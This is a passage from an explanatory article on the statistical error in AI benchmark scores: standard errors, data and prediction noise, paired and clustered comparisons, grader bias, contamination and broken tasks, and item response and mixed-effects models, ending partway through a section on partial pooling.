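# Benchmark Scores as Noisy Estimates: Surrogate Models and Bayesian Optimisation in AI Evaluation

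## What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a rule for grading the answers, that evaluators use to measure what an AI system can do. The result is usually a single number, such as 70% correct, which has some measurement error. A different but equally good set of questions would probably have given a slightly different score. A second run on the same questions might too, because most AI models choose their words partly at random.

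Researchers now apply old statistical tools to AI evaluation, both to describe this kind of error and to plan measurements that keep it small. These tools include the surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute to predict the results of tests nobody has run, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses such predictions to choose the next test. Both are of little use until the evaluator has decided what quantity the score should estimate.

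### From answers to a number

The evaluator gives the system a test input, such as an exam question, a prompt or a longer task, and records the output. A grader then scores the output. The grader may be a person, a second AI model, or a program that checks the output against an answer key.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models the same 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, and the researchers submitted every program to LeetCode's judge. A response scored 1 if the judge accepted its program, and 0 if the program gave a wrong answer, crashed or ran too slowly, or if the response contained no usable code.

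The benchmark score is the average of such grades. With n questions, and sᵢ for the score on question i, it is

s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses the same average for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. In that paper, sᵢ is the fraction of the agent's attempts at task i that succeed, so it is 1 or 0 if the agent tries the task only once.

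According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as though it were the capability itself. For example, they treat a high score on mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically. Statistical vocabulary helps to distinguish the score from the capability.

### Estimand, estimator and error

The estimand is the quantity the evaluator wants to know. The estimator is the rule that turns the data into a number, here the average s̄, and the estimate is the number it produces on one occasion.

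Bias and variance describe how an estimator's results would behave if the whole evaluation were repeated many times. Bias is the difference between the long-run average of the results and the estimand. Variance is the average squared distance of individual results from that long-run average, and the standard error is its square root, which is in the same units as the score. The average squared error of an estimator is its variance plus the square of its bias, so an estimator with low variance is still inaccurate if its bias is large.

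Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, supposes that the questions in a benchmark are random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. On that supposition the average score is an unbiased estimate of the population average. If the evaluator grades each answer simply right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n ).

A model that answers 350 of 500 questions correctly scores 70%, with a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, about 4 points, so it runs from 66% to 74%. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the average of many independent scores approximately follows. The 95% means that if evaluators repeatedly drew fresh questions and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals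 would contain the population average.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. To narrow the interval in this example from plus or minus 4 points to plus or minus 1, the evaluator would need about 8,100 questions.

Adding more questions to a benchmark does not remove bias. The community article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) mentions an agent that did nothing and still passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. If the score is meant to estimate the share of customers' requests that an agent can handle, another thousand tasks of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

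Differences between evaluators can also be much larger than the standard error. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) lists four figures from different evaluators for one model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions: 65.2%, 59.09%, 55.7% and 40.2%. For 198 questions, the formula above gives a standard error of at most 3.6 points. The 25-point gap between the highest and lowest figures is therefore probably due to differences in prompts, settings or grading rather than chance.

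### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A benchmark score can estimate a system's accuracy on Miller's population of questions or on only the questions in the benchmark. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name these two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is the system's expected accuracy on the fixed questions of one benchmark, and generalised accuracy is its expected accuracy on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

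The same average s̄ estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, but its standard error is different for each. The standard error measures how much s̄ would vary across repeats of the evaluation, which use the same questions for benchmark accuracy and a fresh set each time for generalised accuracy.

Suppose that the model with 70% on 500 questions always answers 300 correctly, always gets 100 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100. Its expected score is 350 out of 500. If the evaluator reruns the same benchmark, only the 100 even-chance questions can change the result. The number of correct answers among them has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, which is 1 percentage point of the total, so the 95% interval for benchmark accuracy is about plus or minus 2 points. For generalised accuracy it remains plus or minus 4 points, since a new set of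 500 questions might contain more or fewer that the model always gets wrong.

The gap between the two standard errors can be wider still. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the example of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. It scores 50% on every run, so its score has no sampling error as an estimate of benchmark accuracy. At the opposite extreme, if the model had the same 70% chance on each of the 500 questions, the two standard errors would both be 2.05 points. A single run yields only 350 right answers and 150 wrong ones, which doesn't show how much the answers would vary between runs, so the evaluator has to ask each question at least twice.

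Real data lie nearer to Ye's extreme than one might guess. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. If an analyst pools a model's 99 × 5 = 495 results and treats them as independent, the resulting interval is about half as wide as it should be for new problems, because five attempts at one problem provide less information than one attempt at each of five problems. For the 99 problems themselves, the interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because it counts stable differences in difficulty between problems as noise. These factors are medians over 14 of the models, on one coding benchmark at one setting of the models' randomness, and other benchmarks will give different factors.

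The choice of target can decide whether one model counts as better than another. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), a summary of AI 800-3, compares several models on GPQA Diamond and notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Keller and colleagues also fit mixed-effects regression models, which narrow the interval for generalised accuracy but require further assumptions.

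Ye offers a workable rule for choosing between the fixed questions and the population as the target. The fixed questions are right when the evaluator reports a result on a published benchmark, compares two models on the same problems or audits a particular bank of items. If the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks, as they do in most claims about what a model can reason about, the evaluator should target the population.

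However, Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems in order of date, and they concede that treating these as a random sample is an idealisation. The same must be largely true of any benchmark whose builders collected or wrote questions without first defining a population to sample from. The wider interval therefore allows for chance variation in which questions were drawn, although strictly they were not drawn at random. It does not allow for bias, which would arise if the questions differed systematically from the tasks people care about.

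### The average, the worst case and the failure region

Both kinds of accuracy are averages, and an evaluator may want something else from the same inputs. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a paper from Google DeepMind, set out two aims in a compact notation. Let 𝒳 be the space of all test inputs and x a single input. Let f(x) be the failure score on x, for instance the severity of the model's error, so that larger values are worse. Let p(x) be the probability density of the test distribution, which expresses how often inputs like x turn up. The average failure score is

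S = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx,

where the integral runs over 𝒳 and weights each input's score by how common the input is. On a benchmark of n equally weighted questions, S is just the ordinary average of the n scores. The failure region is

{ x : f(x) ≥ λ },

the set of all inputs whose failure score reaches a threshold λ that the evaluator picks. Its probability is the integral of p(x) over that set, or in plain terms the share of inputs, weighted by how common they are, on which the system fails by the chosen standard.

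The worst case is the largest value of f(x) anywhere in 𝒳. It does not depend on the density p(x), so a disastrous input counts fully no matter how rarely anyone would type it.

These quantities differ widely for the model with 70% accuracy. Let f(x) be the model's chance of a wrong answer on question x: 0 for 300 questions, 0.5 for 100 and 1 for the last 100. The average S is 0.30, and the worst case is 1. With λ = 0.5 the failure region contains 200 questions and has probability 40%, and with λ = 1 it contains 100 and has probability 20%. A developer who wants to repair the model would also want to know which questions are in the failure region, and they can't learn that from an average.

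Random testing suits some of these aims better than others. Five hundred random inputs are enough to estimate an average to within a few points. But if one input in 100,000 triggers a dangerous failure, 500 random inputs have only about a 0.5% chance of including one. The evaluator has to search to find the worst case or a rare failure region.

### Expensive tests and cheap predictions

Every extra test takes time and money. Huang and colleagues point out that a generative model can take seconds to produce one output, and that reliable grading often requires paid human raters or an expensive AI judge. Agents cost much more to test because each task involves many steps. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, and they note that a single benchmark can take weeks if the tasks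 run one after another. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one agent once through SWE-bench Multimodal, a software-engineering benchmark, costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. Ndzomga found a median cost of $3.26 per task on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark. At that price, running a single agent on the 8,100 tasks needed to narrow an interval to plus or minus 1 point would cost about $26,000, if that many tasks existed. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one full run of PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $8,000 for the attempts and another $1,320 for an AI judge to grade them.

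A surrogate model replaces some of these runs with predictions. The evaluator fits it to results on a few inputs and uses it to predict results on the others, ideally with an estimate of each prediction's uncertainty. This works because results on different inputs are related. If earlier models nearly always got two questions both right or both wrong, a new model's answer to one is good evidence about the other. Where no earlier scores exist, Huang and colleagues rely on similarity of content, so an untested input that resembles known failures receives a high predicted failure score.

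Bayesian optimisation uses the surrogate in a loop. The evaluator runs a few tests and fits the surrogate to the results. A rule called the acquisition function then scores each untested input by how useful it would be to test. The evaluator tests the highest-scoring input, refits the surrogate and repeats until the budget runs out. Strictly, Bayesian optimisation searches for an extreme value of f, which makes it a method for the worst case, but much the same loop serves the other aims with a different acquisition function. To estimate the average, Huang and colleagues choose the inputs that most reduce the uncertainty about S, a technique called Bayesian quadrature. To find the failure region, they balance inputs that will probably fail against inputs whose predictions are still uncertain. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes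 a similar method that engineers use to estimate the probability of failure.

The method is much older than language models. In *Bayesian Optimisation*, the report of a November 2025 research seminar, Branke, Hutter and colleagues date its founding ideas to the 1950s and its rapid growth to the years since about 2010. They credit that growth to more computing power, better surrogates and successful applications such as tuning the settings of machine-learning systems.

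A plain average over random questions is unbiased for any model. An estimate that uses a surrogate can have much lower variance from the same number of tests, but it assumes that the new model behaves somewhat like earlier ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for a model unlike those in the historical data, and the estimate may then have lower variance but more bias.

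## How much scores vary by chance

### Repeated runs

The most direct way to measure chance variation is to run the same system on the same benchmark several times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, did this with coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. According to a summary in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they ran each of the six combinations ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in all. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable word, so in principle every run should be the same.

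Success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points. Most papers run each agent only once per task, so Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. They calculated that an evaluator needs about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. The textbook formula gives the same figures for a standard deviation of 1.5 points and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain.

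Results on individual tasks are much less stable than the average. The web-development benchmark *WatchPoint* (2026) includes two sets of first attempts by one model, at temperature 0 and under identical conditions. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other. If such changes are independent and equally likely in either direction, they mostly cancel and typically move the overall score by only about 1 percentage point. They may not cancel within a single project of about 20 tasks. With a second model, one project's score fell from 60% to 25% between two runs under identical conditions.

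Much of the instability comes from borderline tasks. Five runs of one agent on *AgentLens* (2026), another coding benchmark, gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. In all five runs, the agent passed formal verification on the same 15 of 32 test scenarios and failed the same one, while its results on the other 16 varied between runs.

### Data noise and prediction noise

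Repeated runs on fixed questions measure only part of a score's error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this part prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question across runs. The other part is data noise, which exists because the benchmark's builders could have drawn another, equally good set of questions.

To separate the two, let xᵢ be the model's expected score on question i, meaning its average over an unlimited number of runs. A single run gives

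sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is the luck of that run and averages zero on every question. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance. The covariance is zero here, because luck averages zero on easy and hard questions alike. If σᵢ² is the variance of εᵢ on question i, then

Var(s) = Var(x) + average of σᵢ²,

or total variance = data variance + prediction variance. With K runs on each of n questions, only the prediction variance shrinks, and the standard error for generalised accuracy is

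SE = √( (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n ).

Suppose a model answers each of 250 questions correctly with probability 0.9 and each of another 250 with probability 0.5. Its expected accuracy is 0.7, and every xᵢ differs from that average by 0.2, so the data variance is 0.2² = 0.04. An answer that is right with probability x has variance x(1 − x), which is 0.09 for the easier questions and 0.25 for the harder ones. The prediction variance is the average of these, 0.17. The data and prediction variances add up to 0.21, the same as 0.7 × 0.3 in the formula for a single run.

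| Runs per question | Standard error for generalised accuracy (points) | Standard error for benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 0.89 | 0 |

Ten runs nearly halve the standard error for generalised accuracy, but no number of runs can bring it below √(0.04/500), or 0.89 points. Using new questions, where they are available, reduces the error more for the same number of answers. Ten runs on 500 questions produce 5,000 answers, while one run on 5,000 different questions would produce as many with a standard error of 0.65 points.

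Repeated runs on a fixed benchmark cannot reveal data noise, because the questions stay the same. In Wang's example, model A always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B always gets 52. On a fresh set of 100 questions, the number that A gets right would have a standard deviation of 5, so B's two-question lead is very weak evidence of greater ability. Wang therefore criticises Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals, which are computed from prediction noise alone even though the benchmark has fewer than 100 agent tasks.

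An evaluator can instead estimate the data variance from how much the model's average score varies between questions. This needs a correction because an average over K runs still contains 1/K of the prediction variance, which makes the questions look more different than they are. Wang tested this on pairs of models, using five runs per problem on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without the correction, the estimate of data variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

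Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove prediction noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn prediction variance into data variance. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs no longer reduce the total. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this account. Data noise was larger than prediction noise at temperature 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

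### Comparing two models on the same questions

Evaluators usually want to know which of two models is better. If the models answered different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If they answered the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and work with the differences. This is a paired comparison, and the variance of a difference is

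Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is usually positive, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. An unusually hard set of questions therefore lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them much the same. Pairing does not reduce prediction noise, because the random variation in one model's answers to a question is independent of the other's.

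Pairing works best together with repeated runs. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, and both have a 0.9 chance of solving each question in one half and a 0.5 chance of solving each question in the other. With one run each and no pairing, their scores must differ by 5.7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing alone lowers this to 5.1 points, because most of the noise is prediction noise, which pairing does not remove. Ten runs per model lower it to 3.0 points without pairing and 1.6 with pairing.

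Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured these quantities on real benchmarks in a study that came out in December 2025 and that Wang later revised. The study uses millions of question-level results and compares every model with every other, more than 100,000 pairs in total. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these typical values for models near 50% accuracy:

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for significance (points) |
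|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column is a threshold for the observed difference. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all evaluations would miss it, so a dependable test needs a larger true difference or more data.

Wang also compared two versions of a coding model that were trained differently from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training). On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a paired comparison with one attempt per task gave a z-score of 1.7. The z-score is the difference divided by its standard error, and 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance. When Wang averaged each version's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the z-score was 3.5. The data noise here was only about a sixth of the prediction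 noise, and with that ratio, averaging over five checkpoints should raise the z-score from 1.7 to about 3.6. Because the five checkpoints are slightly different models, the result is stronger evidence for one training method over the other than for any single checkpoint.

In most of the paired comparisons, prediction noise was larger than data noise. Total noise was predictable enough to give a rule of thumb. With one run per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. A reader who sees two models near 70% on 500 questions can therefore assume a standard error of about 2 points for the gap and doubt any lead smaller than 4 points. The rule fails on multiple-choice benchmarks when models score close to chance. All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that grade correctness, and the study doesn't adjust for related questions.

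With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another has a 61% chance, enough averaging will distinguish them. But Wang points out that both would score 100% if each gave its majority answer from many attempts.

### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent draws. Many benchmarks contain clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of these questions wrong, so each extra question adds less information than an independent one would.

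Miller introduced clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, to AI evaluation in 2024. The formula adds a term for related questions:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If the model tends to score above its average on both questions of a pair or below it on both, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

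Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary formula gave 0.44. The benchmark was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The clustered figure was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages. It was only 1.1 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test.

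In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the effect of having few clusters on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded a small mathematics model's score on each set. Their standard deviation was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the model's score on the whole pool only 51% of the time.

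When a benchmark takes several questions from each source, the variance of its score is approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as with independent questions, where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74, so using ten variants per template multiplies the variance by about 7.7 and the standard error by about 2.8.

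Clustered methods are also unreliable when there are few sources, because they have to estimate the differences between sources from those few. Qiu tried a cluster bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of whole templates. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the target 85% of the time. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the intervals contained the target 53% of the time if the tasks all came from two code repositories, and 0% if they came from one. Taking ρ from other questions or earlier systems worked better, with coverage of 93% to 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic sets. This value has to come from a comparable model, since ρ differed between systems. It also differs greatly between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, repositories explained only about 3% of the variation in results.

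### Small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval uses a normal approximation based on the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this approximation. They mention the AIME mathematics competition, with 15 problems, and MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions.

The ordinary standard error formula fails most obviously when a model answers all 20 questions of a small benchmark correctly. It gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0 and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 questions are too few to determine the model's accuracy exactly. With 19 correct answers, the interval extends above 100%.

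Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals miss the true accuracy. They chose 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 benchmarks for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the ordinary formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95% coverage.

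For independent right-or-wrong questions they recommend one of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p that is compatible with the observed score, with the standard error computed from p instead of from the score. The Bayesian alternative starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely. After S correct answers out of N, the updated distribution for the accuracy is

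Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S),

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both methods give an interval from about 84% to almost exactly 100%.

In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy had the right coverage at every size. This model is a simple case of the hierarchical models in the next section. They also recommend Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons on small benchmarks. The main simulations somewhat favour these methods, because the data came from the same kind of model that the Bayesian analysis assumes. When they varied the distribution of true accuracies, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the ordinary ones.

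They do not dispute Miller's formulas for benchmarks with thousands of questions. The loss at 100 questions is also modest, and wrongly assuming independence can do far more damage, as Qiu's ten templates showed. But the Wilson interval takes no extra work to compute, so there is little reason to prefer the ordinary formula on a small benchmark.

### Many comparisons on a leaderboard

A leaderboard of nine models allows 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine were equally good and an analyst tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance. A multiple-comparison correction allows for this by setting a stricter standard. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equal. Holm's method sorts the 36 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on until one exceeds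 its threshold.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which presents a software library for significance tests, applied Holm's method to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. The three smallest of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. The other five, including one of 1.5 points, were significant.

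This result depends heavily on the method. The ordinary formula for two independent scores gives z-scores of about 2.2 to 2.4 for the three gaps, so all three would have been statistically significant without the correction. Chandrahas had only each model's overall accuracy and could not pair the results by question. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, so Chandrahas treats three as an upper bound on the number of gaps that are not significant. Most agent leaderboards have hundreds of tasks instead of 14,000, and a gap of 1 or 2 points on them is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

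### Signal and noise

Whether noise changes a ranking depends on how far apart the systems' scores are. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, eight agents attempted every task three times. The standard deviation of each agent's score across the three rounds ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points, though an estimate from three values is very rough, so part of that range is probably chance. The agents' average scores ranged from 12% to 36%. Between any two rounds, only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order, and the agents in those pairs had similar scores.

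Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this observation into a measure of a benchmark's usefulness. They work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where developers train small models to decide, for example, which data to use for a large one. For a group of models of similar size, they define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score,

noise = standard deviation over the last few checkpoints of one training run / average score.

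The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. The study covers 30 benchmarks and 375 models according to its abstract, or 465 models according to its main text.

One experiment used models from DataDecide, an earlier project that trained models of several sizes on each of 25 datasets. It measured how often the small models, with 60 million to 750 million parameters, ranked two datasets in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters did. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this agreement well across benchmarks, but the ratio of signal to noise accounted for 63% of the variation in it. Another experiment extrapolated from small models to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters. Noisier benchmarks tended to have larger prediction errors, though noise accounted for only 43% of the variation in those errors.

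This noise is the variation of a score during training, and it leaves out data noise because every checkpoint answers the same questions. A high signal-to-noise ratio therefore shows that a benchmark ranks models consistently on its own questions, which may not be the questions that matter. Ai2's summary of the work, *Signal and Noise*, reports that the 16 of 57 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios had a better ratio together than the full benchmark, and that choosing subjects this way cut prediction error by 32%. But an average over 16 subjects estimates a different quantity from an average over 57, and subjects picked for their high ratios will tend to look somewhat better than they are.

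### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Repeating the runs or adding more questions of the same kind does not remove bias, which can enter at any step from choosing the questions to grading the answers.

A grader can bias scores. Suppose an automated grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% will score 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 64.5% on average, however many questions the benchmark has. If the grader has the same error rates for two models, a true difference of 10 points between them shrinks to 8.5 on average, but the better model still scores higher. If it favours one of them, the ranking may be wrong. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, cites research in which AI judges were biased by the position and length of answers and favoured their own output. It checks both whether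 a judge repeats its own verdicts and whether different judges agree. The first check detects only noise, since a judge can make the same mistake every time, but the second can expose a bias that the judges don't share.

The wording and format of a prompt can add either bias or noise to a score. If an evaluator uses one format throughout, its effect is the same in every run, so it can't be detected from the spread between runs. Varying the format at random makes the effect part of the prediction noise, which averaging over formats reduces.

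Contamination occurs when a model has trained on a benchmark's questions or solutions. It raises the model's expected score on those questions above its accuracy on new ones, and repeating the run only estimates that inflated score more precisely. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons, contamination and broken questions. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct programs.

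OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' success rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review counted 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at roughly 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any flaws in the others.

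Some of these flaws lower the score and others raise it. Some tests require details that the prompt never mentions, so they reject working programs. Others check too little and accept incomplete programs. The engineers identified these weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

Broken tasks can bias a score by far more than the sampling error. For a score of 80.3% on 731 tasks, the ordinary 95% interval is about plus or minus 3 points. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least a third of those, because the sound tasks make up only 70% of the benchmark. Its success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from (80.3 − 30) / 70, or 72%, if it passed all the broken tasks, to close to 100% if it passed only a third of them. Repeating the run would not narrow this range, because each repeat would use the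 same prompts and tests.

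## Statistical models that separate ability from difficulty and chance

An average score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the ability of the AI model. A model that scores 50% on a hard test may be more capable than one that scores 73% on an easy test. Several statistical methods separate ability from difficulty. They treat each answer as imperfect evidence about both, since neither can be observed directly.

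### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where different students often sit different versions of an exam. In a common form, the probability that an AI model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Discrimination controls how steeply the probability rises with ability around that point.

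Take a stronger model with θ = 1 and a weaker one with θ = 0, and give both an easy question with b = −1 and a hard one with b = 1:

| Model | Discrimination of both questions | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Weaker | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Stronger | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| Weaker | 2 | 88% | 12% |

With a discrimination of 1, the stronger model leads by 15 percentage points on the easy question and 23 on the hard one. Its odds of success, p / (1 − p), are 2.7 times the weaker model's on both questions. Doubling the discrimination widens the gap on the hard question to 38 points but narrows it to 10 on the easy one, because both models now nearly always answer the easy question correctly.

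An analyst estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from the right and wrong answers alone, by finding the values that make those answers most probable. Suppose the stronger model had answered only hard questions and scored 50%, while the weaker one had answered only easy questions and scored 73%. The analyst could still rank them correctly if other AI models had answered both sets, because their results would show how much harder one set was. Without such overlap, the analyst could not tell a strong model on hard questions from a weak model on easy ones.

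The scale of ability is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to fix a zero point, for example by setting the average difficulty to 0. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a similar method to combine many benchmarks into one number, also has an arbitrary scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index's values are harder to interpret because they aren't tied to anything outside it.

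IRT also requires estimating many parameters. A benchmark of 500 questions has 500 difficulties and 500 discriminations, but a single run of one AI model gives only one answer to each question. The analyst therefore needs results from many AI models, or further assumptions.

### Mixed models

A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) adds the assumption that the difficulties follow a common distribution. In a simple version,

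log( p / (1 − p) ) = μ + u, where u ~ Normal(0, σ²).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. μ is a fixed effect, with one value for each AI model, and u is a random effect, with one value for each question. This is IRT with every discrimination set to 1 and u equal to minus the difficulty. The analyst estimates σ, which measures how much the questions differ, so the data for each question are needed only to place that question within the distribution of u.

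Engineers use the same structure in military testing. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes tests in which each test day has a random effect, so that testers can allow for good and bad days and generalise beyond the few they observed. In AI evaluation, the random effect is usually for a question or prompt. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for instance, compared answers to the same prompts across modalities, with and without search, and over several runs. Its statistical models included a random effect for each prompt to account for the repeated observations.

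To estimate a model's generalised accuracy, the analyst has to average the probability of success over the distribution of u, because μ alone determines only the probability on a typical question. If μ = 1 and σ = 2, that probability is 73%, but the average over all questions is 65%. Very hard questions lower the average by more than very easy ones can raise it, since the probability of success on any question cannot exceed 100%.

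### Partial pooling and priors

Benchmarks often contain groups of very different sizes, such as subjects with 200 questions and subjects with five. If each subject is scored separately, the small ones have very noisy scores. Pooling all the questions reduces that noise but hides real differences between subjects. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each subject's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the subject has fewer questions.

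When the scores and the differences between groups are roughly normal, the estimate is

w × (group's score) + (1 − w) × (overall average), with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between groups and SE is the standard error of the group's own score. Statisticians call the movement towards the average shrinkage.

Suppose an AI model averages 70% across subjects, and its true accuracy varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points. It answers 2 of 5 chemistry questions correctly and 80 of 200 law questions, so it scores 40% in both. Calculated from the overall accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.21/5) = 20.5 points for chemistry and √(0.21/200) = 3.2 points for law.

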